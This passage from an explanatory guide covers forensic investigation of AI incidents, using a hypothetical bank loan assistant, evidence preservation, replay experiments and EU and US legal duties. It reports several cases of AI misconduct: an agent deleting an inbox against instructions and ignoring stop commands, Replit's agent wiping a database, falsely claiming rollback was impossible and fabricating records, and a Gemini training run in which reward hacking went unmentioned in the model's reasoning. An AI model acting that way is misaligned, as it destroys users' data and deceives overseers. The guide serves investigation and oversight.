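By early December 2026 none of these proposals had produced an independent AI investigation body with legal powers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. For now the bank would have to set up its own substitute. It could name an investigator who did not build or approve the assistant, invite the model's developer to supply facts but not conclusions, and agree in advance what evidence would lead it to refer the case to the police.

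## Preserving the evidence

The bank's investigator can only work with evidence that survives the first few hours, when the people responding mostly want to stop the harm. Shutting down an AI agent to stop the harm can destroy evidence, because much of what led to the agent's last action is held in its context window and the running program's memory, and both may be lost when the program stops.

AI Investigations reports that in February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, bulk-deleted the inbox of an alignment director at Meta despite an explicit instruction to take no action. It kept going through repeated stop commands until the operator killed the process at the machine. The usual explanation is that the program lost the instruction when it condensed its context window to save space. That explanation is the operator's own reconstruction, and nobody else examined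 it. A copy of the context window could have shown whether the instruction was still there.

### Stopping the harm at the lowest cost

AI Investigations describes four steps of increasing force and advises responders to take the mildest one that stops the harm.

| Step | What it stops | What it costs in evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials at each service it uses | Actions through email, payment, cloud and other accounts | Very little at first, but the agent keeps running, and its failed attempts add text that may push older text out of the context window |
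| Disconnect the network | All contact with the outside world | Local memory survives, but open connections drop, and an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers halts in mid-task |
| Suspend the program | All activity, with memory frozen in place | Any sign of what the agent would have done next |
| Shut the program down | All activity of that program | The context window and working memory, unless someone has already saved them |

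The playbook suggests watching the agent for a minute before acting, if that is safe, because its behaviour is evidence too. If anyone is in physical danger, safety comes first, even if evidence is lost. Responders who have to shut the program down should photograph the screen and note the time and who made the decision. They should also look for scheduled tasks, other agents and new accounts that the agent set up, since these can continue to do harm after the agent stops. The playbook is a first version based on public accounts of incidents, and it says that nobody has yet tested it in a real incident.

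The bank's assistant only gives advice, so the bank has less drastic options. It could send loan enquiries to staff and leave the assistant intact for study. Restoring an earlier version is a standard containment measure, but it could overwrite the suspect one, so the bank should copy the suspect version first. An organisation with poor records has fewer options. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that those who can halt a system but cannot observe it tend to shut down more than they need to.

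### The order of volatility

Investigators examining ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with the processor and memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, divided into nine layers. The table lists these layers from most to least volatile, with the evidence each could provide about tampering, specification error and world change.

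| Layer | How it disappears | Tampering | Specification error | World change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory: the working state of the chips that run the model | New requests overwrite it | Traces of a backdoor becoming active | Internal signs of what drove the answer | Very little |
| Context window | It usually goes when the request ends, unless the operator logs it | Injected instructions | An answer that follows from the approved instructions | Outdated facts the model relied on |
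| Network and tool traffic in transit | It passes unrecorded unless capture is already on | Contact with an attacker's server, or altered replies from a tool | Actions that the task as written invited | What outside services were returning at the time |
| Host memory: the state of the scaffold while it runs | A restart clears it | Malicious code that never reached the disk | The settings really in force | Old figures still in temporary storage |
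| Serving logs | The operator's deletion schedule removes them, if they existed at all | Odd requests, or requests sent to the wrong model | The same harm in ordinary requests since launch | The date when requests began to differ |
| Retrieved documents | Staff edit and replace them | A doctored sheet, and the account that uploaded it | A library that leaves out cheaper products by design | Sheets that were correct when written |
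| Agent traces and stored memory | Later entries replace them, if the scaffold keeps any | False entries planted in memory | Competent steps towards the wrong goal | The step where an old assumption failed |
| Weights and checkpoints | The developer retires them | Differences from the approved weights | The same fault in the approved model | Identical weights, which rule out one rival explanation |
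| Training data and its history | Slowly, if at all | Poisoned examples and their origin | Feedback that rewarded the wrong thing | The conditions the model learned from |

Present tools mostly cannot recover accelerator memory, and recovery usually works only if someone installed the instruments before the incident. For most organisations, the context window is therefore the first evidence they can realistically preserve.

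Evidence of a specification error tends to last longest, because objectives, instructions and test results sit in files that people have reasons to keep. The bank could collect those on the third day. Evidence of tampering with live inputs may last only seconds. Identifying world change requires records from two periods, and investigators cannot recreate records of the earlier period after an incident, however quickly they act.

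The order reflects how quickly each kind of evidence naturally decays, but deletion schedules can change it. AI Investigations warns that many providers may keep logs for 30 days or less, and that deleted email often disappears after about 30 days. It therefore advises asking the provider on the first day to keep everything for the relevant account and period. It also lists two kinds of evidence that the nine layers omit. One is whatever the agent left in the world, such as posts and sent messages, which investigators should archive before anyone takes them down. The other is people's memories, so witnesses should write their accounts before they talk to each other and preferably before they read the agent's output.

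### Who can reach the evidence

An investigator's access level describes what the investigator can obtain. White-box access covers the model's internals, including weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, instructions, documents and settings. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these as rough types, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. The level depends on the investigator's position in a particular case, so a developer has white-box access to its own model but black-box access to a competitor's.

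The bank has grey-box access. Its 140 customers have black-box access, and some may have kept nothing except a loan agreement.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the poisoned advisory assistant, the provider reaches its finding with high confidence, but the firm has only medium confidence in its own. A regulator working from outputs can show that the harm was systematic but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. The regulator also learns that the provider has since updated the model.

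The evidence that lasts longest, and often explains most, usually stays with the developer, while the party harmed sees evidence that decays fast. This general pattern has been called a "volatility reachability inversion". The problem is worst for poisoned training data and for errors in a training objective. It matters less for world change, because the bank can look up past interest rates without anyone's permission. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from a provider, so a customer that wants this evidence has to negotiate access before an incident.

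### Custody and the missing proof of version

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. If one character of the file changes, the string changes completely. An investigator who records the hash when collecting a file can therefore show a court, months later, that the file is the same. A digital signature ties the hash to the holder of a secret key. Neither shows that the file was genuine when it was collected. If the broker had already doctored the product sheet, the hash would only show that the doctored sheet had not changed since collection. To test for interference, an investigator can compare hashes with those of the approved version, as a later section explains.

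The chain of custody is a record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. AI Investigations recommends a timestamped log of every action, an inventory of the agent's accounts and permissions, and a list of open questions. Investigators should then work on copies.

Investigators can preserve weights and datasets this way because they don't change. A document library or an agent's memory keeps changing, so investigators can only take a snapshot and record its time. Without a history of edits, a snapshot from Friday doesn't prove what the library contained on Monday.

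Preserving the evidence is harder when someone else runs the model, because the provider may change the model without changing its name. Suppose the bank reruns its 140 conversations in June and the assistant now recommends the cheaper loan. Someone may have removed a doctored document, or the provider may have updated the model. The rerun is of little use until the bank can rule out an update.

Investigators lack what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. For example, each answer might come with a signed record containing hashes of these components. An investigator could then demand a model whose hash matches the record. If only the provider signs the record, outsiders still have to trust the provider. Hardware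 that measures what it has loaded and signs the result would reduce that dependence.

Until providers offer this, the bank can save the exact model name, version and service address, and ask the provider to retain that version. On the first day, it can also ask the model a fixed set of questions, repeating each one many times, and store the answers. If the answers later change markedly, the bank may no longer be examining the same system. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the system is unchanged, since two versions may agree on those questions and differ on loans.

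### What to save for each explanation

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The lists below group this material by the explanation it helps to test, and an investigator needs the material in every list.

To test for tampering, save:

- the instructions, code, tools and settings as found, with the approved copies;
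- the document library, its edit history and the account behind each edit;
- complete context windows from harmful conversations and from harmless ones on the same days;
- login records, change requests, approvals and a list of everyone who could write to the system;
- the training data and its origins, or a written request that the developer keep them.

To test for specification error, save:

- every version of the objective and the standing instructions;
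- design documents, emails and minutes that show what people intended;
- test results from before approval, including the error rate the organisation accepted;
- the ratings or other feedback used in training.

To test for world change, save:

- a random sample of normal inputs from before the incident, if possible reaching back to the approval tests;
- a sample of the same kind from the incident itself;
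- the conditions assumed at approval, such as interest rates, products and types of customer;
- dated outside records of how those conditions moved;
- monitoring figures, with the date of any change in how the organisation calculated them.

People forget to save the normal inputs because nothing was wrong with them. Staff export the 140 bad conversations, and the deletion schedule removes the thousands of good ones from the winter. The risk office can then describe what customers asked in April but can't tell whether they used to ask something different. The sample of normal inputs should be random, since a folder of complaints or showcase conversations would misrepresent ordinary use. If privacy rules prevent the bank from keeping full text, it can keep just the loan size, type of business and date. Investigators can also compare this sample with the harmful cases when they replay the event.

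To diagnose ordinary defects, investigators need error messages, deployment records and tool responses. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that looks up each customer's order history. When request limits block the lookup, the agent falls back on generic advice. An investigator reading its answers would suspect a weak model without the tool's log, which would point to the blocked lookup.

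Records of what the people around a system did matter too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures in high-risk work, such as unclear roles and checks that people did not really carry out. At the bank, that means keeping a record of what the branch adviser saw on screen and whether anyone overruled the assistant.

Other companies' records may be decisive as well. In an invented case from the Japan AI Safety Institute, one company retrains another company's model for a customer, using wrongly labelled data. Neither supplier has kept logs of the retraining. Nobody finds the cause, and the customer ends the contract.

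### When the agent writes its own record

After Replit's coding agent wiped a production database in July 2025, it told the customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, that it had "panicked" and that rolling back the deletion was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. AI Investigations reports that the agent had also fabricated records, and that nobody had published an investigation as of June 2026.

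The false statement about rollback could have done more damage than the deletion. A customer who believed it might have started rebuilding on the same database and overwritten data that was still recoverable. The statement about panic has little value as an explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without access to its cause. AI Investigations therefore treats an agent's statements as exhibits and advises against asking the agent for its reasons early on, because the question and answer become part of the record being investigated.

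The fabricated records are a more serious problem, because they can corrupt evidence that people would normally trust. An investigator should find out early which files the agent could write to, and give more weight to records it couldn't change. For Replit, these would include the hosting platform's logs, the database's own transaction history and backups. The saved context window would be especially useful, because it would show whether the instruction to freeze changes was still there when the agent issued the deletion command. If it was, the model acted against an instruction in its context; if it had dropped out, the scaffold may have caused the failure. Falsified agent records appear again in the later Hugging Face case.

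### When the company says the data is gone

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs hired an outside expert, who recovered it from a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then found the upload on its servers. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

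On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Juries rarely explain such figures, so nobody can say how much the missing data affected the award.

Data like this can show whether a car failed to register an obstacle or registered it and drove on, and the two faults need different repairs. The recovery was possible because deleting a file often removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents remain until new data overwrites them. Investigators should therefore stop using a device and copy its whole memory, including the parts that appear empty. If they are told that data is unavailable, they should check by asking who searched for it, in which systems and for which period.

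The plaintiffs had access to the computer from the car, but the bank's customers would not have the same access to a model running in a provider's data centre. No outside expert can remove a chip there and read it, so the customers would have to rely on a contract, a regulator or a court order to get the evidence.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but most of them do not apply yet. A 2026 amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but left the wording of the four articles below unchanged.

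| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers must build systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime | December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 19 | Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, where they control them | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities | The same dates |
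| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents and investigate them | August 2, 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* states the logging duty in general terms. Logs must record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after launch and overseeing its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a minimum list, which includes the times of use, the reference database and the people who verified a match. The article does not mention the context window by name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which other EU or national law may change. Six months is short for testing whether the world changed. If a bank discovers in October a problem that began in April, its logs of normal inputs from March may already be gone.

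The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Article 73 reporting duty starts, but the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whom the duty binds in the meantime. The bank may never be covered, because Annex III lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and the bank's assistant recommends products to businesses.

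Where Article 73 does apply, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the applicable limit of 15, 10 or 2 days. After reporting, it must investigate without delay. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes "prior to informing the competent authorities". The provider can therefore proceed once it has informed them. AI Investigations describes the rule as a prohibition on such changes and omits this condition.

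The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule broadly. It would count software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring and edited logs as possible alterations. Even an urgent repair could qualify, so a careful provider would copy the system and send an incomplete first report before making it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Commission had not issued the final guidance when the amendments appeared in July.

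The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. There are exceptions, including some systems that financial institutions provide. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's sole authority report serious incidents to the Office, which can order them to retain data and give it access to the system. The Office could therefore obtain evidence that a harmed customer cannot.

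Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models explains how signatories can meet this requirement. Their reports should include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The code sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for most other serious harm. Signatories also agree to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, compared with the six months for logs.

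American state laws deal more with reporting than with preservation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Neither law would cover a bank that merely uses someone else's model. The bank's main duty to preserve evidence in the United States would come from ordinary litigation rules, under which anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records. Courts can penalise a party that fails to do so. With 140 customers in the wrong loan, the bank should expect a lawsuit from the day the branch manager reports the problem.

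## Reconstructing and replaying the event

Once the bank's risk office has saved its evidence, it can put events in order and then rerun the harmful conversations under controlled conditions. The order rules out anything that happened too late to have caused the harm, and the replays show which parts of the system affected the outcome.

### One timeline from several logs

Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, advises investigators to build a single timeline covering the AI, the software, the infrastructure and any physical equipment. The bank's timeline would draw on its chat log, document library and change-request system, the model provider's release notes and bills, and published interest rates.

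The clocks behind these records rarely agree. To measure the difference, the investigator looks for an event that two systems recorded. Suppose the chat software logged a request for the bridging-loan sheet at 10:02:07 and the library logged the same request at 10:06:19. The library's clock was about four minutes ahead of the chat software's. Several such pairs, spread over the spring, show whether the difference stayed constant or grew. Logs kept in local time also jump by an hour when the clocks go forward. The timeline should keep the original time beside the corrected one, with a margin of error, because two events closer together than the margin cannot be put in order with confidence.

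A gap in a log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded what did. If the provider billed the bank for 1,900 requests on days when the chat log is blank, the assistant was working and the records are missing.

The investigator then marks every change to the model, instructions, tools and data. The bank's timeline might begin like this.

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The approved version goes live | Deployment record |
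| March 9 | The provider begins rolling out a model update | Release notes |
| March 18, 14:20 (within 5 minutes) | Someone replaces the bridging-loan sheet | Library history, corrected for its fast clock |
| March 20 | Interest rates change | Central bank's website |
| March 24 | Earliest harmful recommendation found so far | Chat log |
| April 2 to 4 | Gap: no conversations recorded | Provider's bill |
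| April 11 | A "routine wording update" changes the instructions | Change request |

The wording update came too late to have started the harm, although it may have made it worse. The other three changes remain possible causes. The March 24 entry may be only a background error, so the investigator should date the incident from the week when the rate rose.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

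A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The serving software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and a different word early on can lead to a different recommendation.

Answers can vary even when the operator turns off random choice. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests the chip is handling. In 2025 Horace He, of Thinking Machines Lab, asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with random choice off and got 80 different answers. When he fixed the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a replay depends on preprocessing, retrieved documents, the state of the tools, the copy of the model that receives the request, and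 any update the provider has made since.

Exponent recommends controlling the seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers. That helps, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that it isn't enough by itself. They restored each of 24 saved states of a simulated environment five times, from files with identical hashes. Tools in the environment sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

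With one seed per state, the five restored runs always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not record how far the original run had got in its random sequence. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every replay matched the original. The final score was the same throughout, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the differences.

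Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want investigators to measure how closely an unedited replay matches the live run before anyone interprets an edited replay. A model on a provider's servers may not reproduce the live run exactly, but the bank can compare rates. If staff find harmful advice in 18% of a random sample of spring conversations, an unedited replay should give a rate near 18%. A rate of 3% would mean that the reconstruction is missing something that affected the model's advice.

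The replay also has to preserve the source of each statement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Pasting an entire conversation into one message could similarly distort the replay's result.

Since a single replay may go either way, AI Investigations tells examiners to treat reproduction findings as rates. A rate needs an interval, because another set of runs would give a slightly different figure. For a share p of harmful results in n independent runs, a common 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

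(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

With 36 harmful results in 200 runs, p is 18% and the interval is about 13% to 24%. The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 200 runs were ten replays of each of 20 conversations, the true uncertainty would be larger, because replays of the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

### The three-switch experiment

The risk office can now test the competing explanations. It draws 200 loan enquiries at random from the spring and replays each one once. It decides beforehand that "harmful" means recommending the bridging loan to a customer who qualifies for something cheaper, and the graders don't know which setting produced the answers. The office then repeats the exercise three times, each time changing one setting and returning the other two to their original positions.

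- **Version:** the running version, or the approved one, with its recorded model, instructions, code and tools.
- **Instructions:** as written, or clarified to state what the bank meant.
- **Inputs:** enquiries and interest rates from the spring, or from the previous winter.

Suppose the bank wanted the assistant to recommend the loan with the lowest total cost, but instructed it to recommend the one with the lowest cost in the first year. Most of the bridging loan's fees are due at the end, so it looks cheap in the first year.

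| Setting | Harmful runs out of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: running version, original instructions, spring inputs | 36 | 18% | 13 to 24% |
| Approved version | 35 | 17.5% | 13 to 23% |
| Clarified instructions | 2 | 1% | 0.3 to 3.6% |
| Winter inputs | 30 | 15% | 11 to 21% |

This result points to a specification error, because restoring the approved version changes almost nothing, while clearly stating the bank's intention removes nearly all the harm.

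The result for the winter inputs is less conclusive. The investigator can compare two rates using the standard error of their difference, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). For 18% and 15% it is about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly −4 to +10 points. The new conditions may have had no effect or may account for over half the harm. The office would need about 2,400 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

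The office can also check the replay against its old logs. If winter enquiries produce harmful advice 15% of the time in a replay, the winter logs should contain such advice too. If they contain almost none, something that the replay kept in its spring state must have affected the result. The document library is an obvious candidate, because none of the three switches changes it.

### When two causes need each other

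If the first three rows stayed the same but the earlier winter inputs produced only 2 harmful runs instead of 30, either clarifying the instructions or using those inputs would be enough to lower the rate to about 1%.

The badly worded instruction and the change in interest rates jointly caused most of the harm, and each was a but-for cause of it. In the winter, the loan with the lowest first-year cost was also the cheapest overall, so the wording did little harm. After rates moved, they were no longer the same loan. Removing either cause reduces the harm by 17 points out of 18, so it makes no sense to divide the blame by adding up the reductions, which total 34. The bank can fix the wording but not the market, so the wording is the part to repair, but this doesn't determine responsibility.

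One-at-a-time tests can miss faults when either of two is enough to cause the harm. If a doctored instruction and a faulty calculator each lead the assistant to recommend the bridging loan, removing only one may barely change the rate, because the other still has its effect. The office would then have to change settings together. Three settings with two values each make eight combinations, or 1,600 runs at 200 per combination, which is practical for a chat assistant but perhaps not for an agent that works for hours.

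### What the switches leave open

The version switch can't reveal tampering that happened before approval, because that tampering is in both versions. The approved version would still produce about 35 harmful runs, which would make tampering look unlikely. The next section covers ways to check the approved copy itself.

Clarifying the instructions can also suppress harm that the original wording did not cause. If a broker had doctored the product sheet, a firm rule to compare total costs might lead the assistant to ignore the sheet, and the rate would fall to 1% even though tampering caused the harm. The office should therefore swap the spring document library for an earlier snapshot, first as a whole and then sheet by sheet. Even if the approved version lowered the rate, the office would need other evidence to tell tampering from an ordinary defect, because replays cannot establish intent.

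The office can switch the instructions, documents and tools itself, but the provider has to supply the old model. Seeing no harmful runs under a setting doesn't prove that their rate is zero; a later section gives a bound on the rate.

### Finding the failing step in a team of agents

The bank's assistant gives one answer at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and in a team of agents, one agent's mistake can show up later in another's work. Investigators then want to know which step to replay.

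In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps following from the correction. Where several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each labelling them and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then asked language models to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best method for identifying agents was right 53.5% of the time and the best for steps 14.2%, while some methods did worse than chance.

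Later studies raised these figures, mostly by giving the investigator more to work with.

- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 method based on causal inference that found the right step in 36.2% of cases, against under 15% for earlier methods.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent received as well as what it produced. Their default method named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the inputs and the information about the system's design, step accuracy fell to 17%. Re-running the system from suspect steps raised it to 33.3%.
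- Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a failed run. It found 90.86% of errors that researchers had planted, but only 27.06% of those in natural failures.

The gap in the RecordRoute results suggests that planted errors in benchmarks may be easier to spot than real ones. When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent systems it had not seen in training, its accuracy over all cases was 49.03%, slightly below the 49.38% it would have scored by always naming the last step. The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but an investigator should still treat the output as a list of steps to test. On one set of natural failures, the right step was among RecordRoute's first three choices 78% of the time.

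There may be no single right answer about which step caused a run to fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one failed run can each pass the counterfactual test. Zhang and colleagues would blame the agent that invents a fact, while Chen and colleagues would blame the agent assigned to check it, because the agents could still have recovered until the check failed. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to repairs in different parts of the system.

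Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to attributing failures by reading alone, because a feature common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. In their example, the designers of a safety benchmark had put malicious text in responses from outside services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so finding it there in 84.9% of successful attacks is little evidence that those responses are a weak point.

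Other methods run the counterfactual. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several proposed corrections to a step, re-executing everything after it each time, and counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. When outcomes are random, this rule can count a step as responsible even when the corrections had no effect. If a run would succeed 30% of the time from that point without correction, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. An investigator therefore needs a control group of unedited reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with chance more directly. It resamples a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, although its validation used only synthetic cases.

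### Tracing an answer to a passage, or a model to a chip

Often the suspected cause is a passage in the context window rather than a step. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random selections of sentences from the context and measures how likely the model remains to give its original answer. A simple statistical model then estimates each sentence's contribution. As few as 32 trials gave useful estimates, and the paper showed that the method could help find poisoned passages. For very long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) first tests large blocks of text and then searches only inside those that appear to matter.

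In the bank's case, such a tool might point to one line of the bridging-loan sheet. The office would confirm it by deleting the line and replaying the enquiries. These methods find the text that influenced the answer. That text may be a legitimate fee table that the model applied under a bad instruction. If the same false claim appears twice, the methods can also miss both copies, because removing either one changes little. ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services do not provide.

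Sometimes nobody has a saved copy of the model, for example because it kept learning after its maker installed it on a device and its weights now differ from every other copy. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) shows how to recover such a model from a memory image, a complete copy of what a computer held in its working memory. The paper's tool finds the high-level program objects that describe the model, follows them to the weights in main and graphics memory, and rebuilds the model in a laboratory, where investigators can test it. It recovered all 30 models in the evaluation, but those were image and text classifiers, far smaller than a language model spread across many chips. The method also requires someone to capture the memory before the machine shuts down.

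### Testing the model's own account

An examiner can also ask the model about what it did. AI Investigations distinguishes three places to ask: the original session, a reconstruction of it, and a fresh copy of the model, which has no record of the event. The examiner should leave the original session until last.

An explanation is still useful if it yields a testable prediction. Suppose the bank's assistant attributes its recommendation to the bridging loan's two-day approval. The office can change the approval time on the sheet to two weeks and replay the 200 enquiries. If the harmful rate stays near 18%, speed of approval was not the main reason. If the rate drops sharply, the result supports the explanation.

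The reasoning that models write before answering needs the same treatment, partly because training can change what they write without improving what they do. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found, in simple experimental settings, that penalising a model when its answer mentioned a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning.

In October 2026, Google described a larger example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A training run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. Mentions of hacking, or cheating the scoring, fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.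 Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. The penalized run was small and not part of any released model.

On these figures, if there were 100 hacks at the start, the model would mention about 89 of them. If hacks rose in line with the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would mention about 80. An investigator who counted admissions would report that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

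### Three bugs that looked like a policy

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Some accused the company of deliberately reducing quality to cope with demand. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied this and attributed the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The dates of the fixes below come from FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

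| Bug | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4; later on Google's and Amazon's cloud services |
| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 | The software could drop the likeliest next token | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

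The routing error at first affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistently poor service while others saw nothing wrong. The complaints therefore looked inconsistent and, according to InfoQ, were at first mistaken for normal variation. Anthropic's own tests had also missed the decline.

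On this account, all three were ordinary defects. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's own statement, since outsiders could not inspect the servers. But deliberate rationing should make answers worse at busy hours, whereas bugs should begin and end with particular software changes and affect particular models and machines, as these did. Rationing is also an unlikely cause of the stray Thai characters, since they would save no money.

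The episode also shows why a timeline should not rest on public announcements. The early notice reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) listed two bugs and dated the second from August 26 to September 5. The later account listed three and changed the dates. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on September 17 on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), but FAUN.dev dates the last routing fix on Amazon's service to September 18.

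### Comparing outputs from outside

A customer or regulator without access to the servers can still test whether a system has changed, by asking it a fixed set of questions again and comparing the new answers with the stored ones. Suppose a consumer group sends the bank's assistant 200 invented enquiries in April and gets 36 harmful answers, then sends the same enquiries in June and gets 20. The rate of harmful answers has fallen by 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points, so something has probably changed.

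Other tests compare whole answers and need no definition of harm. The investigator calculates how much the two sets of answers differ, then shuffles the dates among the answers many times, recalculating the difference each time. If hardly any shuffle gives a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied such a test to commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models. With about ten answers per question, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. Of the 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

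A model's outputs can change without its performance getting worse. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out whether the numbers were prime. A fair comparison needs both prime and non-prime numbers.

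Detecting a rare fault takes a large sample. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 200 requests would have expected to hit it once or twice, compared with 32 times in the worst hour. Because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, spreading the sample over many accounts and times of day would have been better. A tester who checks 50 questions separately at the usual 5% significance threshold should also expect two or three false alarms.

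An outside tester can narrow down the source of a change by asking some questions about loans and making other requests unrelated to the bank's products, such as asking for a summary of a paragraph the tester supplies. If only the loan answers change, the documents, the calculator or interest rates are more likely causes than a new model. If the summaries change as well, the tester has reason to ask the bank whether its provider has replaced the model or someone has rewritten the standing instructions.

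## Testing for tampering

A replay can show that a product sheet or a line of instructions changed the assistant's advice, but not who put the text there or why. The risk office therefore needs separate tests for tampering, and the right test depends on where someone could have gained access.

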